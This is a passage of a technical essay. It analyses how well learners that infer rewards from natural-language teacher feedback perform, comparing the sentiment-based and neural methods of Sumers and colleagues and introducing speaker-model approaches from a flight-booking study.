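The form classifier needs its 685 labelled messages, and someone has to write the patterns for colours, shapes and corners, including every synonym that teachers are likely to use. Sumers and colleagues also chose three constants by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping those that worked best. These constants are the multiplier of 30 for VADER's output, the noise variance of ½ and the value of −30 for unmentioned features.

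Most of this would need redoing for a new task. VADER's word list would work unchanged for a kitchen robot, and some of the labelled praise might too, but the patterns for "pink" and "top left" would be useless. But the designer can inspect every step. If the learner misreads "the salmon ones are best", the designer can see that "salmon" is missing from the colour list and add it. The designer can't fix the inference network's weights this way, though the network's training also relies on a synonym list.

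### Where the method breaks down

The features need names that people use consistently. Sumers and colleagues chose shapes and colours that are fairly easy to name, and teachers referred to them in predictable ways. But someone watching a robot arm may write "too jerky", "you're crowding me" or "that felt rushed". A designer would have to decide which measurable properties these comments describe, then list the words for each. If no pattern matches a descriptive comment, f contains only zeros and the regression doesn't update.

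Even with perfect word lists, a single score per utterance can be applied to the wrong objects. "Pink is good, yellow is horrible" works because the comma separates the two judgements. "Pink is good but yellow is horrible" has no punctuation to split on, so VADER combines "good" and "horrible" into one score of about −18. The patterns find both colours, and pink objects fall to about −16 along with the yellow ones.

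Splitting at commas does not help if both halves concern the same trajectory. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give the example "the start is good, but the end is bad". The program would split this into two utterances with sentiments of 13 and −21, where the rule for "but" strengthens the second. If the classifier labels both evaluative, each applies to the feature counts of the whole trajectory, which do not record the order of events. The learner would then estimate the average object's value at about −4.

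Martín-Urcelay and colleagues included a sentiment baseline in their grid experiment that gives every square on the path the same score. They found that such coarse feedback slows learning, because it does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. This baseline corresponds only to the evaluative case. It does not look up features, so the result is not evidence against the way the 2021 learners handle a comment such as "pink is good".

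Sarcasm is harder to handle with rules. *Sarc7* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and generating sarcasm, defines it as remarks that convey the opposite of their literal meaning. Grice gives the example of someone saying "X is a fine friend" just after X has betrayed them, which he treats as an open breach of Quality. The pragmatic learner has rules based on Quantity and Relation but none for Quality, so it interprets such a remark literally.

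VADER has a fixed score of −2 for the idiom "yeah right". However, the toolkit version by Hutto and colleagues checks for idioms only around a sentiment word with at least three words before it, so it does not apply that score when a teacher sends "yeah right" as a complete message.

One sarcastic message can undo a clear earlier one. Say a teacher writes "Yellow circles are horrible", which takes the yellow-circle weight to about −16. The learner then collects five yellow circles anyway, and the exasperated teacher writes "Great job". The sentiment of this message is about +19, and all of f is on yellow circles. The regression counts the new message nearly as much as everything it has learned so far, so the yellow-circle weight ends up at about +1. A human learner would take the contradiction as a sign that the teacher was not serious, but the regression doesn't discount the message because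 it uses a noise variance of ½ for every message, however implausible.

A stronger sentiment scorer might catch some of these cases. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* concludes that larger models were not reliably better at understanding implied meaning, particularly where sarcasm depended on culture, context or emotion. The models it covers are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But no model can detect the sarcasm in this "Great job" from the two words alone. It would also need the list of objects the learner collected and the teacher's earlier comment about yellow circles, and the sentiment step in the 2021 learners receives neither.

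## Which method learned more from human teachers?

With live teachers, the pragmatic learner did best of the three artificial learners, and the inference network scored about the same as the literal learner. Sumers and colleagues also ran two tests on recorded feedback. The pragmatic learner did best in both, but the network scored well below the literal learner in one and well above it in the other.

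### Live games and replayed games

For the live test, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person taught one of the three learners for ten levels. Each level's score is a percentage of the highest possible score for that level, and the results are averages over all ten levels. The learner plays the first level before receiving any feedback, so even an ideal learner would normally average less than 100%.

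The artificial learners also replayed the recorded games of the 104 human pairs. In each game, a learner updated its beliefs using the teacher's recorded message and the human learner's trajectory, because the teacher was writing about that trajectory. For each recording, the researchers used a version of the network that had not trained on that teacher or that reward function.

| Learner | Replayed games (%) | Live games (%) | Live teachers |
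|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Inference network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | 104 |

A recorded teacher cannot respond to an artificial learner's mistakes, because the comments were made to a human learner who may have understood the first time. A live teacher can complain if the network misreads "pink is bad" and goes for pink objects on the next level. All three learners did better with live teachers, but the network gained 9.7 points, more than twice as much as either of the others.

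The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of the human learners, which Sumers and colleagues call near-human performance. But the human learners, unlike the artificial ones, could also see their score. Someone who picked up a single pink square and saw a score of 9 knew the square's value before reading the feedback.

On the other hand, the human learners had to steer the robot against the clock, while the programs only had to select a combination of objects. Some human learners also ignored their teachers. So 44.3% is what ordinary pairs of online participants achieved, and a learner that understood the same messages better could probably beat it.

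The teachers also differed, since those who taught human learners came from Mechanical Turk and those who taught the programs came from Prolific. The replays avoid this problem because they use the Mechanical Turk teachers' messages. In the replays, the pragmatic learner was 6.1 points behind the human learners, although it was at a disadvantage because the teachers had written their messages for the human learners.

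### What the statistics compare

Sumers and colleagues analysed the live and replayed games together in a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effects of several factors at once and accounts for similarity between scores from the same pair. Scores rose over successive levels (p < .001). The two sentiment learners as a group scored higher than the network (t(132) = 3.57, p < .001), and the pragmatic learner scored higher than the literal one (p = .019).

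The family result compares the network with the average of two quite different learners, so it is weaker evidence against direct mapping than it appears, and the pairwise comparisons are more informative. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are simple differences between the average scores, and the last two come from the researchers' follow-up tests on the combined data.

| Comparison | Replayed | Live | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
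|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic minus literal | +7.6 | +8.1 | +7.8 | 2.7 to 12.9 |
| Network minus pragmatic | −12.9 | −7.8 | −11.5 | −19.4 to −3.7 |
| Network minus literal | −5.3 | +0.3 | −3.77 | −11.8 to 4.3 |

The pragmatic learner's lead over the network is clear, since the whole interval for their difference lies below zero. The interval for the network against the literal learner includes zero, so the study does not show that either was better. Nor does it show that they were equally good, because the network could plausibly be almost 12 points worse or about 4 points better.

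The combined estimate of −3.77 also mixes two different results. The network did as well as the literal learner with live teachers, so its deficit comes entirely from the replays, which carry more weight in the regression. If each of the 104 recordings went through all three learners, 312 of the 460 games were replays, and the total of 460 matches the degrees of freedom Sumers and colleagues report. Weighting the live and replay differences by their numbers of games gives −3.5, close to the published estimate.

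Sumers and colleagues write in their abstract that the network approaches the literal learner's performance. This is a reasonable summary of the combined estimate, but it understates how well the network did with live teachers.

The regression didn't allow the gaps between learners to differ between live and replayed games, so the published statistics can't show whether the network's larger gain from live teaching was more than chance. They also give no margin of error for the 7.8 points by which the network trailed the pragmatic learner in live games.

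Sumers and colleagues tested whether live teaching helped the learners in general and found no overall difference between live and replayed games (p = .94), but scores rose faster over the ten levels in the live games (p = .02). They attribute this to teachers adapting their feedback to what the learner did. That is plausible, but the Prolific teachers may also have been clearer writers. This would produce the same pattern, because no teacher can affect the first level and the benefit would build from there.

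### Feedback pooled from many teachers

In the third test, a program drew a message and its trajectory at random from the whole human corpus, updated the learner, and had it play 100 levels that were not part of the original game. It then drew another message, usually from a different teacher. Sumers and colleagues repeated the procedure five times for each of the ten divisions of the data, and again tested the network only on teachers and reward functions outside its training. The procedure works only if all the messages in a run reflect the same preferences, so the program presumably swapped colours and shapes as it had for the training data.

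They ran the test on all the feedback and then on each form separately:

| Learner | All feedback (%) | Evaluative only (%) | Descriptive only (%) | Imperative only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Inference network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |

The network beat the literal learner by 7.1 points, after trailing it by 5.3 points in the replays. It also beat the pragmatic learner by 3.9 points on evaluative feedback alone. The pragmatic learner kept its lead on descriptive feedback, which provides the most information for its rule about unmentioned features. The table has no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.

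The published table leaves the network's imperative score blank, and the text does not explain why. This is probably because the network's input does not include what lay in each corner of the level, so the network could not connect "top left" to what was there. The other two learners did much worse on imperatives than on anything else, but imperatives appear in only 6% of episodes and can't have affected the overall scores much.

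The network scored lower on all feedback combined than on evaluative or descriptive feedback alone. One would expect a mixture of the two to score in between, as it did for the other learners. Something else in the corpus probably lowered the network's score, such as the imperatives or the episodes in which the teacher wrote nothing.

Sumers and colleagues conclude from the regression that the network learned to use most of the literal information in the messages, while the pragmatic rules captured what teachers implied. This conclusion seems to understate what the network learned. It beat the literal learner by 15.6 points on praise and criticism, so it must have learned something about these comments that the literal learner's fixed formula does not contain.

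All three learners scored higher in the pooled test than in the replays, by 9.9 points for the literal learner, 14.3 for the pragmatic learner and 22.3 for the network. Some of the rise comes from the timing of the scores rather than from pooling. In the replays, the first of the ten scores comes before any feedback, but in the pooled test every score follows at least one message. The pooled average therefore leaves out the untrained score and includes one after the tenth message. For a learner that improves from about 0% to 55% over ten messages, this difference alone adds 5.5 points.

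That could explain about half of the literal learner's rise but only a quarter of the network's. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the network is sensitive to individual teachers' habits. If a teacher always uses an abbreviation that never appeared in the network's training data, all ten of that teacher's messages may be nearly useless to it. When messages are drawn at random from many teachers, such messages turn up only occasionally.

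The pooled test is a good measure of how well each learner interprets a typical message. It is less relevant to a household robot, which has to learn from the few people it lives with and can't average away their habits. But the robot's owner can see what it does and correct it, which neither the replays nor the pooled test allows. The live result should therefore count most in judging which method learns more from a human teacher.

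### Was the contest fair?

The sentiment learners began with far more knowledge of language, which came from VADER, the designers' word lists and the hand-labelled messages. The network started without these and had to learn, from about 310 episodes at a time, both that "gj" is praise and that praise applies to whatever the learner has just collected.

Sumers and colleagues also tuned the noise variance of ½ for the sentiment learners and reused it for the network. They don't report tuning it for the network. If the network's predictions were less accurate than this variance implies, the learner was too confident in them.

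The paper does not state which games the grid search used. If it used the recorded human games, the sentiment learners had already been fitted to the replay test, while the network faced unfamiliar teachers. There is little sign that this mattered, because both sentiment learners scored higher with the new live teachers than in the replays.

The network had its own advantages. It trained on the true reward values, which the sentiment learners never used, and on the same game with similar players. It also benefited from the designers' synonym lists through the rewritten training examples.

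The comparison was reasonably fair for practical purposes. The pragmatic learner would have been the best choice for a designer with a few hundred recorded games and a task whose features have obvious names. Writing the word lists takes little work when there are only three colours, three shapes and four corners.

The comparison is a much weaker test of whether directness itself is a handicap, because the network also differed from the pragmatic learner in its knowledge of language, its training data, its inputs and the way it combined episodes. To isolate directness, the researchers needed to hold these constant, for example by building both kinds of learner on the same pretrained language model. They could also have trained the network on increasing amounts of data to see whether the gap closed. They suggested a hybrid of the two approaches as future work and thought the learned approach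 would benefit from more data, but they ran none of these experiments.

The study's best-controlled comparison is between the two sentiment learners, which differ only in the pragmatic rules. These rules added about 8 points in both the live games and the replays, and 12 points with pooled feedback. This is good evidence that a learner gains a lot in this game by using what teachers leave unsaid. But it isn't evidence against direct mappings, since a network can in principle learn the same habits from examples. After training on only about 310 episodes, the network matched a learner with a hand-built vocabulary in the live games, a respectable result for a direct mapping of its size.

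### What the scores say about current models

The 2021 network's 35.0% can't be used to predict how well a direct mapping built on a current language model would do, because that network lacked the knowledge of English that pretrained language models start with.

The sentiment scoring is also dated, since a language model could now identify the sentiment and the target features in place of VADER and the word lists. Both methods would improve, but we can't predict from the 2021 results which would improve more.

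Martín-Urcelay and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the choice of language model matters. They ran the comments people had written in their grid experiment through several models with the same prompts. When participants had received instructions on how to phrase their comments, the agent was off the target path for an average of 4.7 of its ten steps after four comments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 2.3 when Perplexity's sonar-reasoning model interpreted the same comments.

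This was also a replay test, because the participants had written their comments for an agent that used GPT-4o. The other models learned from reactions to paths their own agents might never have taken, so live teaching could have changed the results. These models are well over a year old, and current ones may do better still.

The sentiment baseline in the same study never produced a perfect path, whereas the main system did so in 25.5% of experiments. This comparison differed from the 2021 one, however, because Martín-Urcelay and colleagues told participants in the sentiment condition to write only how good or bad the path was, and did not include a network trained directly from text to reward.

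The advantage of the pragmatic rules might shrink with current models, which are trained on a great deal of ordinary conversation. *PragReST* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to infer implied meanings, cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models still struggled with such inferences. Newer models have surpassed the ones in those studies, and the *PragReST* training shifted a model's preference from literal readings towards intended ones. A direct mapping built on such a model might learn what "pink circles" implies without a hand-written rule.

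The source of the feedback has also changed. The 2021 scores come entirely from people typing in a chat window. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from language, covers comments from a tool, another model or the agent itself.

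## Why can a direct mapping from text to reward fall short?

The inference network had six likely handicaps, not all of which should be blamed on its mapping text directly to reward. Sumers and colleagues demonstrated only one, by giving the network messages and checking its output. Two are conjecture. The other three follow from how they built the network or combined its predictions, and more training data would not remove them.

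### Rare phrasings

When Sumers and colleagues tested the trained network on individual messages, it handled praise, criticism and positive descriptions correctly but failed on negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad". They call such descriptions rare and conclude that more data would help the network, but they did not test this by training it on more.

This guess is plausible. Descriptions appeared in 34% of episodes, so the roughly 310 episodes in each training run probably contained about 100 descriptions, and only a small share of those were negative. The rewritten copies of the episodes added no new phrasings.

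With so few examples, the network probably extrapolates from more common messages. In those, a colour word usually raises the values for that colour, while "bad" lowers the values of whatever the learner has just collected. Suppose the network adds the two effects. If the learner has just taken pink squares and the teacher writes "yellow is bad", the network wrongly raises the value of yellow and lowers the value of pink squares, which the teacher didn't mention.

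Word averaging makes the pattern harder to learn. The word "bad" makes up a third of the average in a three-word message but only a twelfth in a twelve-word message, so the network has to detect the same combination of words at different strengths. Still, "yellow is bad" and "yellow is good" have different averages, and with enough examples a hidden layer can learn to separate them.

A pretrained encoder would already have processed many sentences in which something is bad, but it is less certain to have learned negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), Truong, Verspoor and colleagues report that smaller text encoders still do not capture negation properly. They used large language models to generate varied examples of negation and hedging, then saw a large improvement when they used the examples to train an encoder based on BERT, a widely used pretrained encoder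 from 2018. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) cites less encouraging experiments, in which BERT and two similar encoders still had trouble after training on additional negation pairs.

"Yellow is bad" contains a negative word but no negation, so it should be easier for such an encoder than "yellow isn't any good". A better encoder would probably fix the failure that Sumers and colleagues found. The model might also need training examples chosen to teach it how to handle "not" and "don't".

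### Word order

Averaging does completely erase the difference between "pink good, yellow bad" and "yellow good, pink bad". If e stands for a word's embedding, both messages become

(e_pink + e_good + e_yellow + e_bad) / 4

When the trajectory is the same, the network receives identical inputs and must give identical outputs, even though the two teachers want opposite things. This follows from the architecture, so no experiment is needed to show it, and more data cannot fix it.

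The rewritten training examples make both readings equally common. Whenever a teacher in the corpus wrote "pink good, yellow bad", the program also created a copy with the colours swapped. The two versions have the same averaged text but opposite rewards, so the network can distinguish them only by the objects the learner collected. If the learner collected nothing, the network can do no better than predict the same values for pink and yellow.

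Splitting messages at commas, as the sentiment learners do, would fix this particular example. It would not fix "pink is better than yellow".

The same problem occurs in systems that match images with captions. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves that if a text encoder depends only on which words a caption contains, then "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" get the same embedding. No image encoder can then do better than chance at telling which caption is correct.

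Modern encoders avoid this by making each word's embedding depend on its neighbours, so "pink" has a different embedding next to "good" than next to "bad". Averaging these embeddings therefore preserves some information about word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measured how far shuffling a text's words moves its average embedding, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. Between mild and complete shuffling, the similarity to the original fell from 0.906 to 0.729 for the language model T5 and from 0.890 to 0.724 for BERT. For T5's context-free word embeddings, which resemble the ones in the 2021 network, it stayed at around 0.90. The choice of encoder also matters, since the averages from GPT-2 and RoBERTa were less sensitive to order than those from T5 and BERT.

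An encoder that can represent word order may still make little use of it. Lo measured the distance between captions and their swapped versions in 18 deployed text encoders and found it was only 25–35% of the maximum that the theory allows. Lo attributes this to the training objective. A caption almost never competes with a swapped version of itself, so ignoring word order barely increases a model's loss. Guessing between two captions gives a loss of 0.69, so if one comparison in a thousand involved such a swap, learning the correct pairing would reduce the average loss by only about 0.0007. The encoder that came closest to the maximum, NegCLIP, had been trained on swapped captions.

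Reward regression has the same weakness. If word order matters in only 1% of messages, the error from ignoring it is divided by 100 in the average loss, and a network trained on a few hundred episodes may never learn to use word order. But the information is probably available to learn. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that CLIP, the best-known of these caption-matching models, fails to preserve which attribute belongs to which object when it compares text with images, but not within the text alone. A feedback interpreter needs only the text side, so a better encoder and some training messages in which order matters should be enough.

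### Missing context

"Top left would have been better" refers to objects the learner did not collect, and the network's input contains no information about them. At most, the network can learn that "would have been better" is mild criticism of the trajectory. This limitation also comes from the architecture, so neither more data nor a better encoder would help.

Adding the layout to the input would let the mapping learn about corners while remaining direct. Nine counts for each of the four corners would expand the input from 39 entries to 75 and add 4,608 weights to the hidden layer. But the mapping might not learn much about corners from this corpus, because imperatives appeared in 6% of episodes, which would be about 23 of the 388 that remained after balancing.

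The sentiment learners could look up the objects in a corner because their designers gave them the layout and a rule for using it. Their advantage on these messages comes partly from this extra information, and the 2021 results can't show how much the rule itself contributed.

Large language models run into the same limit. In the grid experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, one participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the model's input contained neither the path nor the star. Another told the agent to go back to its first attempt, which was also missing from the input. The developers could fix the second problem by including earlier trajectories, but they couldn't include the gray path because it was the answer the agent was supposed to learn.

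They instead told participants what the system would not understand and encouraged them to describe positions relative to landmarks on the grid, such as a couch. The instructions raised the accuracy of the resulting labels by 19.1%. Without them, no agent learned a perfect path within four comments. The instructions also doubled the agreement between human readers about what the comments meant, so some of the original comments were probably ambiguous even to people.

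### Individual styles

The network improved more than the other learners when its feedback came from many teachers instead of one. Sumers and colleagues suggest that it may be vulnerable to individual teachers' ways of writing, but they did not measure how its errors varied between teachers.

Suppose the network's error on a message is the sum of two parts, one that is the same for everything a particular teacher writes and one that varies from message to message, each with a variance of 4. Averaging ten messages from one teacher reduces only the second part, so the variance of the average error is 4 + 4/10 = 4.4. Averaging one message from each of ten teachers reduces both parts, so the variance is 4/10 + 4/10 = 0.8.

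Pooling also spreads out the messages of teachers who misunderstood the task, so they no longer ruin a whole game. But this should help every learner, so it does not explain why the network gained the most.

If individual styles are the problem, the remedy is feedback from more teachers, rather than more messages from the same ones. The balanced data contained 98 teachers with about four episodes each. Another forty episodes from each of them would teach the network a lot about those 98 people but much less about a new teacher. Researchers could test this conjecture by varying the number of teachers while keeping the number of messages fixed.

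A pretrained encoder would help with unfamiliar abbreviations but not with differences in what people mean by the same word, since one teacher's "good" may be another's "great". *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses the reverse problem, in which people who agree about an answer give it different ratings. It uses a language model to turn each person's rating and written explanation into a new score based on a common rubric. The new scores were closer to those that people gave when using that rubric.

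The coloured-shapes teachers gave no ratings, so an interpreter would have to infer each teacher's scale from their reactions to several trajectories. The inference network can't do this because it processes each message in isolation. A direct mapping could learn to do it if it also received the teacher's earlier messages.

### What the teacher leaves unsaid

The designers gave the pragmatic learner a rule that unmentioned features are probably bad, but they gave the network no such rule. The pragmatic learner's higher scores show that such rules help a sentiment learner, but Sumers and colleagues did not test how much the network had learned on its own about what unmentioned features imply.

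It had good reason to learn something, because its training examples contained the true values of all nine features, including those the teacher never mentioned. All 36 reward functions also use the same nine values in different arrangements, so the nine values always have the same sum, which we can call S. The network's best predictions are averages, and averages of terms with a fixed sum have that same sum:

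Σₖ E[Wₖ | u, τ] = S

A perfectly trained network therefore cannot raise its estimate for pink squares without lowering its estimates for some other features. In this game, "pink squares are good" is evidence that other features are worth less, even if the teacher did not mean to imply anything about them. The literal learner has no access to this regularity, which may be one reason the network did so much better on descriptive feedback. However, a network trained on a few hundred episodes will have learned the regularity only approximately.

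The network could learn the teachers' habits from the same examples. If teachers who write only "pink circles" usually have high values for pink circles, regression will learn this without a rule about neutral sentiment. More data and an encoder trained on ordinary conversation should both help. A researcher could test this by giving the network the message "pink circles" and looking at its other eight outputs.

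Learning what silence means has an advantage over a fixed rule, because the meaning depends on the setting. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) asked GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, to predict the ratings that about 10,000 baseball fans had given their day at the stadium, using only each fan's written explanation of the rating. On a scale from 0 to 10, its predictions were on average about one point too low overall and 1.64 points too low for fans who gave a 7 or 8.

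Hong and colleagues, who work at the text-analysis company Dimension Labs, argue that fans rated the whole day but wrote about whatever stood out. Someone could give the day a 10 and then complain about parking. When fans in that survey didn't mention something, it had often been fine, but the pragmatic learner's rule would count the omission as a negative. The gap could also come partly from how language models use number scales, and the study did not separate this effect from the fans' habits. Still, applying the pragmatic rule from the game to a customer survey would probably make the predictions worse.

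### Vague messages and fixed noise

The last handicap lies outside the network, in the step that combines its predictions from successive episodes. That step uses the same noise variance of ½ for every message, even an empty one. If prediction ŵᵢ has noise variance vᵢ, the learner's estimate for a feature after several episodes is

μ = Σᵢ (ŵᵢ / vᵢ) / (1/25 + Σᵢ 1/vᵢ)

The term 1/25 comes from the learner's initial belief.

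In an invented example, an informative message leads the network to predict a value of 8 for pink squares. In the next episode the teacher writes nothing, and the network predicts 1. With a noise variance of ½ for both predictions, the estimate is (16 + 2) / (0.04 + 2 + 2), or about 4.5. The estimated value of pink squares has fallen by almost half, although the teacher has said nothing new about them. If the empty message has a noise variance of 25 instead, the estimate is (16 + 0.04) / (0.04 + 2 + 0.04), or about 7.7.

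The damage grows over a ten-level game:

| Predictions for one feature | Estimate with noise ½ throughout | Estimate with noise 25 for empty messages |
|---|---|---|
| 8, then 1 once | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 8, then 1 nine times | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| −5, then 1 nine times | 0.4 | −4.0 |

In the last row, the fixed noise changes the sign. The learner would start collecting objects that the teacher had clearly described as harmful.

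Shrinking every value by the same factor can lead the learner to rank objects wrongly, even though the order of its estimates stays the same. The learner draws its weights at random from its current beliefs, and this randomness can hide small differences. Suppose one informative message leads to predictions of 8 for pink squares and 5 for pink circles, and nine empty messages then lead to predictions of 1 for both. With fixed noise, the two estimates end up 0.3 apart, and the learner ranks them the wrong way round in about 17% of draws, compared with about 0.3% if the empty messages have a variance of 25.

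The network predicts a value near 1 for an empty message because the squared-error loss trains it to predict the average over all the reward functions consistent with the message. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) describes the same effect in models that predict the representation of a missing stretch of text. The average is a good prediction for images, where the surroundings often nearly determine the missing part, but missing text may have many different completions, and their average may not match any of them.

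An average near zero is the right prediction for a message that contains no information. The mistake is to treat that prediction as a precise measurement, because the message then counts as evidence of low value. This follows from the update rule, though nobody has measured how many points the network lost in the game because of it. More data or a better encoder would not help, because the message has no information to extract and even a perfect network would output the average.

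Probability theory provides a better way to combine messages. If two messages are independent once the weights are known, then

P(w | u₁, u₂) ∝ P(w | u₁) · P(w | u₂) / P(w)

For an empty message, P(w | u₂) equals P(w), the belief before any message, so the two cancel and the learner's belief doesn't change. This rule requires a whole distribution for each message, but the inference network outputs only a mean.

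A network can learn to output a variance as well. *UPLME* (2025) does this for empathy scores, using a pretrained encoder with one output for the score ŷ and another for the variance σ². In its simplest form, the loss for one example is

½ (log σ² + (y − ŷ)² / σ²)

A large σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong score but increases the logarithm term, so the network can't minimize the loss by predicting a large variance for every text. If the average squared error for some kind of text is e, the loss is lowest when σ² = e. The network learns from its own errors which texts are hard to score. A feedback interpreter trained this way would give an empty message a large variance without a hand-written rule.

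Developers have made similar changes to the reward models that score language models' responses. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) describes a model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and uses disagreement between several models to detect unfamiliar inputs. Both measures would be useful for comments. The standard deviation could capture the uncertainty in "ok", which is vague to everyone, and disagreement could flag "gj", which is unclear only to a network that wasn't trained on it.

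Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested whether such estimates can be trusted. They trained a model to predict a range for each score and to give less weight to scores with a wide range. On HelpSteer, a set of responses with human ratings, its predictions explained 54% of the variance in ratings for the half of the responses it was most certain about. A model without uncertainty estimates explained 36% on randomly chosen halves. This is decent evidence that a model can identify its unreliable scores, at least for inputs similar to its training data.

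The argument about averages applies only to inputs that resemble the training examples. Unfamiliar inputs can distort the scores in a different direction. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared four reward models across 23 languages and found that they gave higher scores where they were more uncertain. A reward model may therefore give a high score to a comment in an unfamiliar language or style even when it can't extract any information from the comment.

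### One small network or direct mapping in general?

Most of these faults are specific to a small network from 2021. Another direct mapping can use an encoder that accounts for word order, take the level's layout as input, and output a variance with each value. The sentiment learners also fix the noise at ½, so that fault isn't unique to the network. The literal learner has some protection because a comment about pink squares doesn't directly change its estimate for yellow circles, whereas the network makes new predictions for all nine features with every comment.

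Some evidence suggests that such upgrades work. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes rewarding an agent based on a model's estimate of whether its actions match an instruction. An earlier version of the model used fixed word embeddings and counts of the agent's actions, much like the inference network. Agents did better when the model used BERT and the full sequence of actions. The experiment changed both parts at once, so it does not show which one mattered. It also used instructions rather than feedback.

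A pretrained encoder still needs suitable training data. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, trained encoders to score political texts, for example on how much a speaker in Congress was grandstanding. After training on 500 comparisons between pairs of statements, an encoder called DeBERTa produced scores that had a rank correlation of 0.67 with human scores, about as high as the best result from prompting a much larger model. With all 32,308 comparisons, the correlation rose to 0.78. Training the same encoder by regression on the scores, which is closer to what Sumers and colleagues did, required more data, and its error did not fall steadily as the data grew.

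Prompting a language model can avoid the training. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a short instruction and no examples, and 67% of its predictions were within one point of the fan's own rating. The model went directly from text to a number, and current models are much stronger. But the task was easier than the coloured-shapes game in one important way, because the model only had to predict an overall rating, not work out which features were responsible for it.

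Some of the difficulty may come from the text itself. "Pink is good" does not specify whether pink squares are worth 3 points or 9, and no interpreter can recover a number that the teacher did not express. Demonstrations can supply the missing amounts, as in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*. *QuickLAP* (2025), a method for robots that share control with a person, combines comments with physical corrections. A language model identifies which features a comment concerns and how they should change, and the robot updates its reward weights using both sources. This approach resembles sentiment decomposition but doesn't need a word list.

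The only handicap that comes from directness itself is that the mapping needs examples that pair text with true rewards. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues make the same objection to neural networks that map language to rewards. A designer can quickly write down that "bad" applies to the colour next to it, or that "pink circles" is probably a recommendation, but a direct mapping has to learn both from examples.

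## Does it help to model why the speaker chose those words?

A direct mapping estimates p(θ | u), the probability of each possible reward function θ given the words u. A speaker model runs in the opposite direction and estimates p(u | θ), how likely a person with reward function θ would be to choose those words. The listener then gets back to the reward with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | u) ∝ p(u | θ) · p(θ)

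Here p(θ) is the listener's belief before the message. In a flight-booking study, a listener with a speaker model chose the right flight 4 to 5 percentage points more often than two direct alternatives. But a listener with the wrong model of the speaker can do worse than one that interprets the words literally.

### Two readings of the same scores

Suppose a traveller has one of two reward functions. Under reward A, the traveller likes JetBlue and low prices. Under reward B, only JetBlue matters. A program scores how well two phrases fit each reward:

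| | "the JetBlue one" | "the cheap one" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 4 | 2 |
| Reward B | 4 | 0 |

The traveller says "the JetBlue one". The two scores in that column are equal, so a direct reading gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each.

A speaker model divides each score by the total for its row to get the probability that a person with that reward would choose the phrase. The probability of "the JetBlue one" is 4/6 with reward A, because the person might have mentioned price instead, and 4/4 with reward B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of B after hearing the phrase is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6.

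The extra evidence for B comes from what the traveller left out. Someone with many strong preferences has many suitable phrases available, so a message about only one feature suggests that the others matter less. The pragmatic learner in the coloured-shapes game needed a hand-set rule to draw conclusions from what the speaker didn't mention, whereas here the conclusion follows from the division.

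A direct mapping could learn the same answer from examples. If 300 travellers had reward A and 300 had reward B, about 200 of the first group and all of the second would say "the JetBlue one". B would then be correct for 300 of the roughly 500 people who used the phrase, so a network trained on enough of these messages would also give B a probability of about 0.6. The two approaches agree with unlimited data, so any advantage of the speaker model must come from needing fewer examples.

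### The flight-booking game

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a two-player game. One player is a customer with hidden preferences over eight flight features: four airlines, price, number of stops, longest stop and arrival time. Each preference is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are 5⁸ = 390,625 possible reward functions. The other player is an assistant who has to book the customer's flights.

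In the first round both players see three flights, and the customer describes the best one. In each later round they see three new flights, and the assistant either picks one or asks for another description. A correct pick earns 25 points, a wrong one loses 100, and asking for another description loses 20. The customer therefore has a reason to give information that will still be useful in later rounds.

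Mechanical Turk workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some utterances, such as "i like the flight that is $64", only identified a flight. Others listed general likes and dislikes, and many, such as "one stop that is short", did a little of both.

Lin and colleagues built their speaker model as a mixture of these two aims:

p(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

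M is the set of flights on offer. The action term covers a customer who wants the right flight now. The model finds the best flight under θ, then gives a higher probability to phrases that would lead a listener to choose it. The reward term covers a customer who describes lasting preferences, whatever flights are available. Lin and colleagues set α, which they call the speaker's nearsightedness, to 0.5.

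The toy case shows that a customer's silence about price is weaker evidence when mentioning price would not have helped identify the flight. Suppose that the same flight is best under A and B, that it is the only JetBlue flight, and that two of the three flights are cheap. "The cheap one" would not identify the flight, so a customer who only wants to get it would say "the JetBlue one" under either reward, and the action term is 1 for both. With α at 0.5, the phrase has a probability of 5/6 under A and 1 under B, and the probability of B falls from 0.6 to about 0.55.

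Both terms use BERT to encode the utterance and a small network to encode the flight or the reward. The score for the pair is the inner product of the two encodings. To turn scores into p(u | θ), the model would have to divide by a total over every sentence a person might write. Lin and colleagues instead divided by a total over short utterances from the training data.

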